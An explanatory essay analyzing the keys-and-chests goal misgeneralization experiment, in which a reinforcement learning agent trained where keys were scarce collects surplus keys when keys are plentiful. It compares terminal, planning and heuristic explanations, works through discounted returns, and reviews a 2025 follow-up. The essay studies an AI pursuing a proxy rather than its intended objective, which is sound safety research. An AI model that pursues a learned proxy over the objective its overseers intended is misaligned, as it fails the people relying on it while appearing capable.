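# The keys-and-chests experiment: did the agent want keys, plan badly, or follow a rule fitted to scarcity?

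## The game, and the terms needed to discuss it

The keys-and-chests experiment is a study in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The program, called an agent, moved through computer-generated mazes that held keys and chests, and it earned reward only when it opened a chest. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it kept gathering more keys than it could use.

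It is unclear why the agent fetched useless keys, since no key ever earned it anything by itself and fetching one takes time. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent as having learned a goal of its own, to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. But an agent with the right goal and a poor plan could behave the same way, as could one following a habit formed where keys were rare. Distinguishing these explanations requires some terms, most of them from reinforcement learning.

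### Reinforcement learning, as far as the game needs it

At each step, an agent of this kind receives an observation (here, the picture on a game screen), makes a move, and receives a reward, a number that is usually zero. The policy is the learned mapping from what the agent sees to what it does. In the keys-and-chests experiment, the policy was a neural network that turned the current picture into a move, with no memory of earlier pictures.

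Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. The agent is never given the rule that determines the reward or told to open chests. It receives a number after each move, and the training procedure makes moves that led to high numbers more likely. After training, rewards no longer change the policy, which turns pictures into moves whether or not a reward follows. Its behavior in a new maze therefore depends on what it happened to learn in training, regardless of what the researchers would reward there.

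Timing counts too. The discount factor, written γ, is a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, training aims at a high value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it, and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore makes a detour slightly less rewarding, even in a game that has no penalty for wandering.

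Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization, a standard method in which the network learns both a policy, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward from the current state. Training makes a move more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turns out worse. Because the critic does not choose moves, a trained agent can head for something that its critic rates poorly, and a high rating is only indirect evidence about what the policy will do.

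A program generates the mazes, so the agent regularly meets walls in new places, and coping with those is ordinary generalization. In this experiment, the mix of objects also changed between training and test. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift and the new conditions "out of distribution". Success in training is weak evidence about behavior in those conditions, since two policies can earn the same reward in every training maze and still behave differently in the test.

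### Barnett's game

Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019. An agent moves around a maze-like grid. It automatically picks up any key it steps on, and it can carry any number of keys. When it steps onto a chest's square while carrying a key, the chest opens. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up both. An agent without a key can walk across a chest's square, but nothing happens. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and for nothing else.

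Each opening uses up one key and one chest, so the agent can earn no more rewards in a maze than there are keys or chests, whichever is fewer. In a maze with four keys and eight chests, it can open four chests and needs every key to do so. With eight keys and four chests, it can still open only four, and half the keys are useless. A key is surplus if no chest is left for it to open. Once the agent carries as many keys as there are closed chests, every key still in the maze is surplus.

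Barnett wanted the game to demonstrate, simply enough for anyone to follow, a failure that AI safety researchers had so far mostly debated in theory. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had suggested creating a "mesa-optimizer" to study. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its trainers rewarded. Such a model could do everything right in training, where the same moves serve both objectives, and then skillfully pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

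Barnett hoped that making keys scarce would produce the wrong objective. When chests are plentiful, an agent that has just picked up a key will nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. An agent that only chased keys would therefore open plenty of chests and earn a good reward, so training would do little to correct it. Barnett added that the designer could cut each training episode short so that the agent would almost never run out of keys to chase.

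For the test, Barnett would reverse the ratio of keys to chests. An agent that wanted keys would then spend its time collecting them and earn little reward. He also suggested using test mazes much larger than any in training, to rule out poor navigation as the explanation for a low score. An agent that crossed a large maze easily and picked up many keys, but opened few chests or none, could hardly be lost. Comparing the agent with hand-coded ones would be a further check. Barnett liked the game partly because it resembles human evolution. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, and people still crave them now that they are plentiful, sometimes so much that it harms their ability to reproduce.

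Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, a game in Procgen, which is a suite of arcade-style games whose levels are generated by a program. The agent trains on many-chests levels, which have twice as many chests as keys, and is tested on many-keys levels, which have twice as many keys as chests. Barnett was interested in inner search, but Langosco and colleagues write that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization, and that the failure they study can occur without it.

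### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

The intended objective is what the agent is rewarded for in training, which here is opening chests. The behavioral objective is the reward the agent appears to be maximizing, judging from its behavior. The two can be impossible to tell apart during training, usually because of a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended objective in training but not elsewhere. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), the best way to pursue the proxy is much like the best way to pursue the intended objective in most training situations, but radically different in some new ones.

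CoinRun, another Procgen game, gives the clearest example. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right end, next to a wall, so reaching the coin also meant reaching the end of the level. In the test, they placed the coin at random locations the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The intended objective was to get the coin, while the behavioral objective was something like "move right".

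The reward in CoinRun was correctly specified. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out in retelling the case, the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. But the coin was in its usual place in every training level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went after it much more reliably in the test. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin responded to it somewhat. It missed the coin less often than the researchers calculated a policy would if the coin were invisible and could be hit only by accident.

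Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent still acts capably in new conditions but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The term comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), and researchers still use it in much the same sense. For instance, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes an agent that behaves competently but toward the wrong objective.

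In a capability failure, by contrast, new conditions leave the agent without the skill or understanding it needs to reach the goal. In slides on their work, Langosco and colleagues give an example from CoinRun in which the contrast of the image is changed. The skills the agent learned on normal images then fail to carry over, and the question of which goal it is pursuing hardly arises.

Other cases are less clear. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward. Shah and colleagues count a failure as one of goals only if the agent can still achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, they count it as a failure of capability. An agent might navigate a maze expertly but misunderstand what keys are good for. Whether it has a wrong goal or lacks a capability depends on how broadly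 one defines "capability", and the keys-and-chests agent may be such a case.

Calling an agent's behavior goal misgeneralization also assumes little about what is inside the agent. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require an internal representation of a goal, or a "desire" to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues likewise speak of the reward that an agent appears to optimize. So the term can correctly describe the agent's behavior in the keys-and-chests experiment without explaining what produced it.

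### Ends, means and rules

An agent seeks a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps the agent get something else. A woman who buys a train ticket to visit a friend wants the ticket instrumentally. If the friend comes to her instead, it would be odd for her to keep buying tickets. Similarly, a key in Barnett's game is useful for opening chests, and stops being useful when there are no more chests to open.

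In CoinRun, the coin happened to be at the end of the level during training, but getting there does nothing to produce a coin. A key does help to open a chest, in the test mazes as much as in training, until the agent has enough keys. Langosco and colleagues therefore list keys and chests as a separate kind of case, in which the agent learns an objective that is only instrumentally useful for the intended one. This makes the behavior harder to interpret. Running past the coin to the far wall in CoinRun is already suspicious, but even a perfect player of the chest game collects keys. The only possible signs of a problem are collecting more keys than the agent needs and the order in which it collects keys and opens chests.

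The diagnosis might be easier in an agent with a different design. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that predicts how much reward those results will bring. A bias in the reward model would give the agent a wrong goal, while an error in the other model would give it wrong expectations about its actions. Better predictions of results would normally help, but they could make things worse if the reward model were biased, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal. The keys-and-chests agent has no such separate parts to inspect. Its network learned to turn pictures into moves, so any goal or expectation it has must be implicit in that mapping.

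Three explanations of the surplus keys are therefore possible. The terminal reading is that the agent came to seek keys for their own sake. The planning reading is that the agent seeks opened chests but is wrong about how to get them, for example because it overestimates how much one more key will help. The heuristic reading is that the agent follows a rule that works where keys are scarce, such as heading for any key in view, and that this rule does not depend on a represented goal.

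## The original experiment: what was trained, seen and left unmeasured

Two years after Barnett proposed his game, a group of researchers who had met through the AI Safety Camp built it and trained an agent to play it. Koch, Langosco and colleagues first reported the result in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), calling it an objective robustness failure. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published a revised version at a machine learning conference, renaming the failure goal misgeneralization and adding a chart of the agent's reward. The experiment is a small part of this work. The 2021 version covers it in three paragraphs and two screenshots, and describes nearly all of the agent's behavior in one long sentence and a caption.

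### From Heist to keys and chests

In the standard game of Heist, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues describe in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the player has to steal a gem behind a network of locks. Each lock opens only to a key of its own color. A level has up to three keys, according to *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of an agent that plays the game. The player cannot get past a lock without finding the right key, so the locks largely determine the order of play.

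Koch and colleagues kept the maze but replaced the gem and the colored locks with Barnett's chests and interchangeable keys. The agent can therefore collect keys and open chests in almost any order, as long as it has a key when it reaches a chest. This makes the order worth studying, which it would hardly be in the standard game.

Every training level was a many-chests level, so the agent never received any feedback on what to do when keys were plentiful.

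Koch and colleagues argue that a failure of this kind has three preconditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when conditions change, some proxy must roughly track the reward in training, and that proxy must stop tracking the reward in the test. The mazes were meant to meet all three. Koch and colleagues add that meeting them does not guarantee a failure, since an agent might still learn the intended objective.

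They also point out that the proxy in this game is imperfect, unlike the one in CoinRun. An agent that ignored chests would have earned reward only from those it happened to open.

### The training run

The agent trained with proximal policy optimization for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, an average of 2,000 steps per level. According to the settings Koch and colleagues list, it played 256 mazes in parallel and took 256 steps in each between rounds of updates, which works out to about 3,000 rounds. A run took around 30 hours on one graphics processor. The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away kept about 90 percent of its value.

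These are the default settings that Cobbe and colleagues published for Procgen, so unusual settings are unlikely to explain the result. Cobbe and colleagues also found that agents trained on few levels do much worse on new ones, and that closing this gap can take as many as 10,000 levels. The keys-and-chests agent trained on 100,000, so it should have been able to find its way around an unfamiliar maze, as long as the mix of objects was the same as in training.

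### An agent without memory that carries keys

Koch and colleagues chose to give the agent no memory. They adapted an existing network but left out its recurrent component, which passes information from one step to the next, so their network was purely feedforward. They also did not use frame stacking, a common substitute for memory in which the agent sees the last few pictures together.

Such an agent cannot remember picking up a key, but it can see how many it has, because the adapted game, like Heist, shows the player's keys in the top right corner of the screen. The screen also shows the whole maze. Cobbe and colleagues offer a variant of Heist, meant for testing memory, that shows only a small patch around the player, but Koch and colleagues list the ordinary "hard" setting.

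At each step, the agent saw a picture of the walls, its own position, the keys still in the maze, the closed chests and the keys it was carrying, which appeared as icons in the corner. In principle, it could tell whether another key would be surplus by comparing the number of key icons in the corner with the number of closed chests. The picture was small, 64 pixels by 64, and the network may not have learned to make this comparison. But if the agent fetched a surplus key, it cannot have done so because it forgot what it already held.

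The agent had no record of its own recent moves, so it could not detect that it was repeating itself. Whenever the same picture comes up, the network gives each move the same probability, so an agent that walks into a corner may keep doing so until it happens to sample a different move or the episode ends. The lack of memory seems to matter little in ordinary Procgen games, since Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with and without memory score about equally well, but it may have mattered more in this experiment.

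### What the agent did when keys were plentiful

Koch and colleagues report that in many-keys levels the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. The detours earned no extra reward, and they would have lowered the agent's discounted return by delaying the last reward.

According to the text, the agent gathered all the keys before opening "the last chest", but according to the caption, it did so before opening "any remaining chests". These wordings don't settle whether the agent typically opened most chests along the way and saved only one, or left several until it had collected every key.

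The agent also sometimes got distracted by the key icons in its own inventory display and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving the remaining chest or chests shut. The icons only show keys the agent already has, so it could gain nothing by reaching them. The attempt looks more like a reaction to the sight of a key than a step toward opening a chest. The agent's lack of memory may help explain why it kept trying for so long.

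Koch and colleagues describe an agent that routinely opens chests late. The only chests they specifically describe as staying shut are in the episodes where the agent chased its own inventory. The experiment can be easy to misremember as one in which the agent hoarded keys and left the chests unopened, perhaps because the CoinRun agent did run past its coin and Barnett had hoped for an agent that would open few chests or none.

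However, the chart that Langosco and colleagues added in 2022 shows that the agent's average return over the course of training was much lower on many-keys levels than on many-chests levels. Opening chests late may not fully explain the gap, because a late reward counts in full unless the chart applies the discount. Episodes in which the agent got stuck, a time limit and the greater difficulty of finding scarce chests could all have contributed.

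Koch and colleagues summarize the agent's behavioral objective as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. This excludes empty goals, such as making whatever moves the policy makes.

By that standard, the summary explains the detours for surplus keys well. It explains the chests less well, because "sometimes" fits almost any rate of opening them. It predicts the agent's pursuit of the icons only with the added assumption that the agent treats a picture of a key in the corner as a key in the maze.

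jbkjr and Langosco (2021) presented the same results on the forum LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr is Koch's username). A commenter soon wondered whether the agent's goal might be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests, and asked if it did open every chest when it was not stuck. Such an agent would have a complete routine for earning the reward, though with a wasteful first half, unlike an agent that visits chests only now and then. The published description fits both.

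### A prediction from 2019

When Barnett proposed the game, a commenter predicted that the outcome would depend on how much of the maze the agent could see. The commenter argued that an agent that could see the whole maze would more easily discover the best policy, which was to go to the nearest key, then the nearest chest, and so on. An agent that alternated in this way would do just as well when keys were plentiful.

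The commenter thought Barnett's failure was more likely if the agent had a memory of where it had been but could see only a five-by-five patch around itself, so that it had to explore. In training, it would do well to pick up any key it saw and, if it had a key, open any chest it saw, as long as the mazes never let it reach a second key without passing a chest. In the test, it would probably keep picking up the keys in view and not spend time looking for chests, though it would still open any it came across.

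The agent that Koch and colleagues trained could see the whole maze, yet it went out of its way for every key, including surplus ones. This is nearly the opposite of strict alternation, in which an agent holds one key at a time and picks up extra keys only when they lie on its way to something else. The commenter had said only that a full view would make alternation easier to find, so the result does not refute a firm prediction. It does show that an agent can fail in this way even when it sees the whole maze.

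The agent behaved much as the commenter expected a nearsighted agent to behave. It kept picking up the keys it could see and opened some chests in the process. Because it had a full view, it could see every key.

Koch and colleagues did not report a version with a restricted view, so we don't know whether hiding most of the maze would have made things worse. They also don't describe the order in which the agent took keys and chests in many-chests levels. It may have alternated between them there only because a chest was usually closer than the next key, and stopped alternating when chests became rare. Or it may have gathered keys first all along, with little effect on its performance in those levels.

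### What the papers leave out

Koch and colleagues describe how often the two behaviors occurred only with the words "routinely" and "occasionally". They do not report how many surplus keys the agent took, how often it got stuck on its inventory or how many chests stayed shut. The videos accompanying the paper are examples and cannot establish a rate.

The CoinRun experiment measured failure more carefully than the keys-and-chests experiment did. It counted how often the agent died or got stuck, which was scored as a failure of capability, and how often it reached the end of the level without the coin, which was scored as a failure of objective. A similar count for keys and chests would be valuable, because the agent that chased its inventory icons was stuck in much the same way. If such episodes account for most of the missing reward, the low return in many-keys levels is weaker evidence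 of a wrong goal than it seems.

The experiment also has no baseline for chest openings that happen by chance. An agent that wanders through a maze carrying many keys will open some chests by accident. Without a figure like the one Langosco and colleagues calculated for an invisible coin in CoinRun, an early opening does not show that the agent was heading for the chest. Barnett's hand-coded players, one seeking only keys and the other playing optimally to open chests, would have helped here too.

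Langosco and colleagues also didn't publish any analysis of this agent's internals. For CoinRun, they mapped which parts of the picture most affected the critic's estimate of future reward, and found that the end wall appeared to matter more than the coin. A similar map for keys and chests might have shown whether the estimate responded to surplus keys or to the icons in the corner, though it would only be indirect evidence about the policy.

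Langosco and colleagues also do not say how many agents the description covers, only that the behavior was consistent across multiple random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. A follow-up to another experiment in their paper suggests that the number could matter. In that experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it nearly always chose the star. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* describes a simplified version with more than 1,000 agents. Their preferences could change when only the training seed differed, and some agents were outliers. The keys-and-chests agents may well have been more uniform, but that is hard to judge without knowing how many seeds were used.

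The papers do not give the number of keys and chests in a level, the time limit or the rule for ending an episode. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version of the game in 2025, specify all three. Their levels have either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, and an episode ends after 128 steps or as soon as the agent has opened as many chests as the level allows. They also measured how many keys the agent was carrying on average. These figures cannot be assumed to hold for the original experiment, which used different mazes.

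The numbers of keys and chests affect how the 2022 chart should be read. If the test levels swapped the training numbers, the maximum return would be the same in both, and the whole gap in return would reflect worse performance. If the numbers changed in some other way, part of the gap might reflect a lower maximum return in the test levels. The time limit also matters, because an agent that gathers every key first may still be on its way to the last chest when the episode ends. With a few hundred more steps, it might have opened every chest.

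The rule for ending an episode affects how to interpret the main observation, that the agent gathered keys first. If a many-keys level ended when the last chest opened, the agent had to take any surplus keys before then, whatever its reason for taking them, and an agent that valued keys for their own sake would do well to leave that chest until the end. If the level continued after the last chest, such an agent could have opened the chest whenever it was close by and gone back to collecting, so gathering the keys first would need some other explanation.

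## What a key is worth when keys are scarce and when they are plentiful

Koch and colleagues report only the ratio of keys to chests, so this example uses invented numbers. The training level has 3 keys and 6 chests, and the test level has 6 keys and 3 chests. The real levels may have had more or fewer objects, but the main results below depend only on the ratios.

With K keys and C chests, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. In the training level this limit is 3 because there are only 3 keys, so another key would raise it to 4 but another chest would not change it. In the test level there are fewer chests than keys, so another chest would be worth one more reward and another key would be worth nothing.

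In training, the reward the agent can get depends only on the number of keys, and every key is worth one opened chest. In the test, half the keys are worth nothing, but any key could be among them, because a key becomes useless only when the agent already has enough others to open every chest.

The training level also has a surplus, but of chests. Even a perfect player finishes it with 3 chests still shut. During training, a chest left closed at the end therefore didn't necessarily mean a missed reward, whereas a leftover key always did.

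### A difference that play cannot change

The number of closed chests in a level minus the number of remaining keys, including those the agent holds, stays constant however well or badly the agent plays. Picking up a key moves it from the maze to the inventory, opening a chest removes one chest and one key, and nothing else in the game adds or removes chests or keys. The difference is therefore always 6 − 3 = +3 in the training level and −3 in the test level.

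In symbols, let c be the number of closed chests, m the number of keys in the maze and h the number of keys the agent holds. Then

c − (m + h) = C − K

throughout the level.

The keys in the maze are surplus once h ≥ c. In the training level, c = m + h + 3, so the closed chests always outnumber the keys in hand by at least 3, and no key is ever surplus. Nor is a key ever surplus in any other level with twice as many chests as keys. If every training level had this ratio, the agent never encountered a surplus key in 200 million steps of training, even in its early games, when it played badly, because no mistake can produce one.

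In the test level, no key is surplus until the agent picks up its third. The keys left in the maze then become surplus, no matter how many chests the agent has already opened. Each of the first three keys it picks up is as useful as a key in training.

The argument counts all the objects in a level, including those the agent cannot reach. In their version of the game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues place walls at random and do not require a clear path to every object, so some objects may be unreachable. If walls confine the agent to an area with three keys and two chests, it can come across a surplus key even though the level as a whole has plenty of chests. Koch and colleagues do not mention unreachable objects in their mazes.

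### What training could and could not teach

The training and test levels have no state in common, because chests outnumber keys in every training state and keys outnumber chests in every test state. During training, the agent never lost reward by taking a surplus key or gained any by leaving one alone, so 100,000 training levels gave it no more information about surplus keys than one level would have.

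The network could still have learned a rule that works in both kinds of level. Networks often cope with pictures they have never seen, and this one had to do so in every new maze. Strict alternation between the nearest key and the nearest chest is one such rule, because it never requires comparing the number of keys with the number of chests. Had the network learned it, the lack of surplus keys in training would have done no harm. The constant difference explains why training did not correct a habit of taking every key, but not why the agent acquired one.

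Training did push the agent to open chests. But the rules "take every key and open chests" and "take every key that can still open a chest, and open chests" require the same moves in every training level, and differ only when there is a surplus key.

Koch and colleagues compare this ambiguity to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a researcher tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. Several rewards may explain everything the agent has done so far but predict different behavior elsewhere. Here the agent is in the researcher's position, since many objectives fit the rewards it received in training.

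When the rewards do not settle the matter, the outcome depends on the network's inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its design and the way it learns. Koch and colleagues list several conditions that make a network more likely to learn a proxy:

- The proxy is simpler than the intended objective.
- The reward is sparse, while the proxy offers more frequent feedback.
- The reward is hard to predict without the proxy, and the proxy itself is easy to predict.

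They add that if the reward is hard to predict, a larger network may be less likely to fail, because it can model the reward better.

Keys meet some of these conditions. A rule about keys alone is simpler than one that compares keys with chests, and in training the number of keys exactly determines the attainable reward. But picking up keys is no more frequent than earning reward, since a perfect game in the training level has three pickups and three openings. Keys are useful as a proxy mainly because they are simple to track and each one comes before the reward it makes possible.

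Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result about when a proxy can survive training. They call a level non-distinguishing if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy is also optimal for the intended objective. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall well short of the intended objective. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training can end with any policy whose return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may end with this one. The policy will do badly wherever distinguishing levels are common.

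The theorem shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how likely training is to produce it. It also applies only loosely to the keys-and-chests experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe levels with few keys as only approximately non-distinguishing, because taking keys too early delays the reward.

### The cost of taking the keys first

How much that delay costs depends on the distances and the discount factor. Suppose that the agent always needs 10 steps to reach the next object, and that the discount factor is 0.999, as in the experiment. If it alternates between keys and chests in the training level, it opens chests at steps 20, 40 and 60. Its discounted return is

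0.999²⁰ + 0.999⁴⁰ + 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 2.88.

If it takes all three keys first, it opens the chests at steps 40, 50 and 60, for a return of

0.999⁴⁰ + 0.999⁵⁰ + 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 2.85.

The agent loses about 1 percent. In the test level, alternating again gives 2.88. Taking all six keys first delays the openings to steps 70, 80 and 90 and gives about 2.77, a loss of about 4 percent.

| Invented level | Order of play | Steps at which chests open | Discounted return | Chests opened |
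|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 keys, 6 chests | Alternate | 20, 40, 60 | 2.88 | 3 |
| Training: 3 keys, 6 chests | All keys first | 40, 50, 60 | 2.85 | 3 |
| Test: 6 keys, 3 chests | Alternate | 20, 40, 60 | 2.88 | 3 |
| Test: 6 keys, 3 chests | Open two chests, take all other keys, open the last chest | 20, 40, 90 | 2.85 | 3 |
| Test: 6 keys, 3 chests | All keys first | 70, 80, 90 | 2.77 | 3 |

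The fourth row matters because it is unclear from the original description how many chests the agent saved for the end. In this example, the loss from its detours is about 1 percent if it saved one chest and about 4 percent if it saved all three. Roughly a quarter of the larger loss comes from taking the three useful keys early, and the rest comes from collecting the surplus keys, which delays every chest by another 30 steps.

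With three keys to use, there are only five orders of pickups and openings in which the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. When all the distances are equal, alternating is the best of the five and taking every key first is the worst, so in the training example the choice of order changes the return by at most 1 percent.

In a real maze the distances differ, so the best order depends on the layout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculate the best possible return in each of their levels by comparing 21,600 sequences, which combine the five orders with every choice of keys and chests. They point out that a short detour to collect several keys can be worthwhile if it lets the agent open later chests sooner.

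For example, suppose two keys lie 2 steps apart, two chests lie 2 steps apart, and the keys are 30 steps from the chests. The agent starts 10 steps from the first key. If it alternates, it opens the chests at steps 40 and 100, for a return of about 1.87. If it takes both keys first, it opens them at steps 42 and 44, for a return of about 1.92. Gathering keys first gives a return nearly 3 percent higher in this layout, so training may have rewarded the habit in some mazes and penalized it in others.

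The penalty was small partly because the discount factor was close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, taking all the keys first in the equal-distance training level would reduce the return by about 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Over a long training run, even a 1 percent difference might affect what the agent learns. But the return probably varied much more than that from maze to maze for reasons unrelated to the order of play, which would have made the difference harder to learn from.

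### Why the return may have fallen

Delay alone cannot explain the much lower return on many-keys levels in the 2022 chart from Langosco and colleagues. In the example, delay lowers the discounted return by at most 4 percent. Even with 30 steps between objects instead of 10, taking all six keys first would lower it by only about 11 percent. If the chart shows undiscounted returns, delay does not lower the return at all as long as the agent has time to finish.

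A shortage of chests also doesn't make a level much harder for a good player. If we replace every key in a training maze with a chest and every chest with a key, any successful route through the original maze works in reverse, because each key that came before a chest becomes a chest that comes after a key. The two routes are equally long, apart from the walk from the starting point to the first object. The trained agent may still have found such mazes harder, because it learned in mazes where a chest was usually close by.

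A time limit could have had a much larger effect. In the example, the agent needs 60 steps to finish the training level, in either order, and 90 steps to finish the test level if it takes all the keys first. A limit of 100 steps would not affect its score in either level. With a limit of 75, it would open all three chests in training but only one in the test, and with a limit of 65 it would open none in the test. An agent that opened two chests early would fail to open only the last one. According to the documentation for EnvPool, a software library that runs many copies of a game at once, each Procgen game has its own timeout.

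The agent also sometimes got stuck trying to reach the key icons in its inventory. How much this lowered the average depends on how often it happened and how many chests were still shut. If the agent got stuck in one of every five test episodes with one chest left, its average would fall from 3 chests to 2.8, or to 2.4 if all three were left. Koch and colleagues say this happened only occasionally, so it probably cannot explain a very large drop by itself. Gathering keys first would make the problem worse, though, because it fills the inventory with icons while more chests are still shut.

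The gap could also reflect a lower maximum return in the test levels, which is consistent with the published ratios of keys to chests. If, for example, the training levels had 4 keys and 8 chests and the test levels had 4 keys and 2 chests, a perfect player would score half as much in the test.

Finally, the agent may have neglected the chests, opening those it passed and making little effort to reach the others. Neglect would be the strongest evidence that it was not pursuing the intended objective, but the chart does not distinguish neglect from the other causes. A time limit or a lower maximum could produce a large drop even if the agent would have opened every chest with enough time.

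### A critic that counts keys

The critic could also have learned a rule that was true only in training. For example, it could count all the keys left in the level, including those in the inventory, and predict one reward for each. If we ignore the discount, its predictions would be correct in the training level as long as the agent eventually uses every key. It would predict 3 at the start, 2 after the first opening, and 0 when the last key is gone.

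In the test level, the same critic predicts 6 at the start, when the agent can earn only 3. Each opening lowers both the prediction and the attainable reward by 1, so the prediction is always 3 too high. After the agent opens the last chest, the critic still predicts 3 more rewards.

Other critics could be just as accurate in training but wrong in a different way outside it. For example, if every training level had 3 keys and 6 chests, a critic could count the closed chests and subtract 3.

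| What the critic computes | Training, at the start | Training, after one opening | Test, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys left | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Closed chests minus 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The smaller of keys left and closed chests | 3 | 2 | 3 |

All three critics make the same predictions throughout training, but only the third is right in the test. The second would leave out chests that the agent could open. It also works in training only if the levels are all the same size, because otherwise the number to subtract would change from level to level. The first, which counts keys, works for every size as long as chests outnumber keys, so training in levels of many sizes would rule out the second critic but not the first.

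This example shows what the training rewards allow. Koch and colleagues did not test whether their critic actually counted keys. Even if it did, its overestimate could not directly make the trained agent pursue a surplus key, because the critic does not choose moves. But a connection could have formed during training, because the policy and the critic in their network share the layers that process the picture. If those layers learned to track keys because that helped the critic predict reward, the policy could have come to rely on the same information.

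Training on levels with plentiful keys could have corrected such a critic. It would have predicted 6 rewards where the agent could earn at most 3, and the training procedure would have adjusted the network to reduce the error.

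## The 2025 version, in which some training mazes had plentiful keys

An agent trained only on many-chests levels never encounters surplus keys. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game and mixed many-keys levels into the training, in shares ranging from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. They then tested the agents only on many-keys levels. They also tried training methods that look for the levels an agent handles badly and train it on those.

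### The rebuilt game

The agent is a mouse in a 13 by 13 grid. The level generator makes each square a wall with a probability of 25 percent, then places the mouse, keys and chests on free squares. Each level has either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, a greater imbalance than the two to one of the original experiment. An episode ends when the mouse opens its third chest or after 128 steps. As before, the discount factor is 0.999 and the network has no memory.

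The mouse's network takes as input five grids of ones and zeros, called channels, rather than a picture of a game screen. The channels separately mark the walls, the mouse, the closed chests, the keys still in the maze and the inventory. Each key the mouse holds sets one cell in the top row of the inventory channel to one. A held key therefore looks nothing like a key on the floor, whereas the original agent was sometimes distracted by inventory icons that resembled the keys in the maze.

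### What counts as a distinguishing level

In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still lose true reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the proxy in this game as a reward for keys as well as chests, for example 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. They never trained an agent on this reward. An agent that maximized it would usually take long detours for keys in a many-keys level and open chests later than it should.

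The same study's cheese mazes are easier to classify. If the cheese is in its usual place, the same route is best under both the proxy and the intended objective. With keys and chests, the best order depends on the layout and sometimes includes a detour for several keys. In some many-keys levels, every key might lie on the shortest path through the chests, so taking them all adds no distance. In some many-chests levels, an agent might do much worse by taking keys too early. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore count a level as distinguishing if it has 10 keys and 3 chests, whatever its layout, and call this classification approximate.

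Under these rules, a reward on the last of 128 steps still keeps 88 percent of its value, so the delay from hoarding keys can alone reduce the return by at most 12 percent. A larger loss means that the agent left some chests unopened.

A capable hoarder should usually have time to open the chests. Two random squares on a 13 by 13 grid are on average fewer than 9 steps apart, ignoring walls. A mouse that visited all ten keys and then all three chests in random order would need about 110 steps, and one that always went to the nearest key would need far fewer. Walls lengthen these routes and put some objects out of reach. Even so, an agent that skillfully pursued the proxy and valued chests at least a little would open most of the chests it could reach.

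### Ordinary training fails until many-keys levels are common

For ordinary training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used domain randomization, which draws new levels from a fixed mix for each round of training. They trained five agents on each mix for 400 million steps each, varying only the random seed. They then ran every agent for 512 steps, or at least four episodes, in each of 256 many-keys levels.

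The agents did poorly until about 10 percent of the training levels had plentiful keys. That was the largest share tested short of 100 percent, so the threshold is rough. Even an agent trained on a 1 percent mix played at least about 30,000 episodes with plentiful keys, since a run lasted 400 million steps and each episode took at most 128. But the program ran 256 mazes in parallel, and with that mix only two or three of them had many keys on average. In the other 250 or so, the agent had no reason to leave a key alone.

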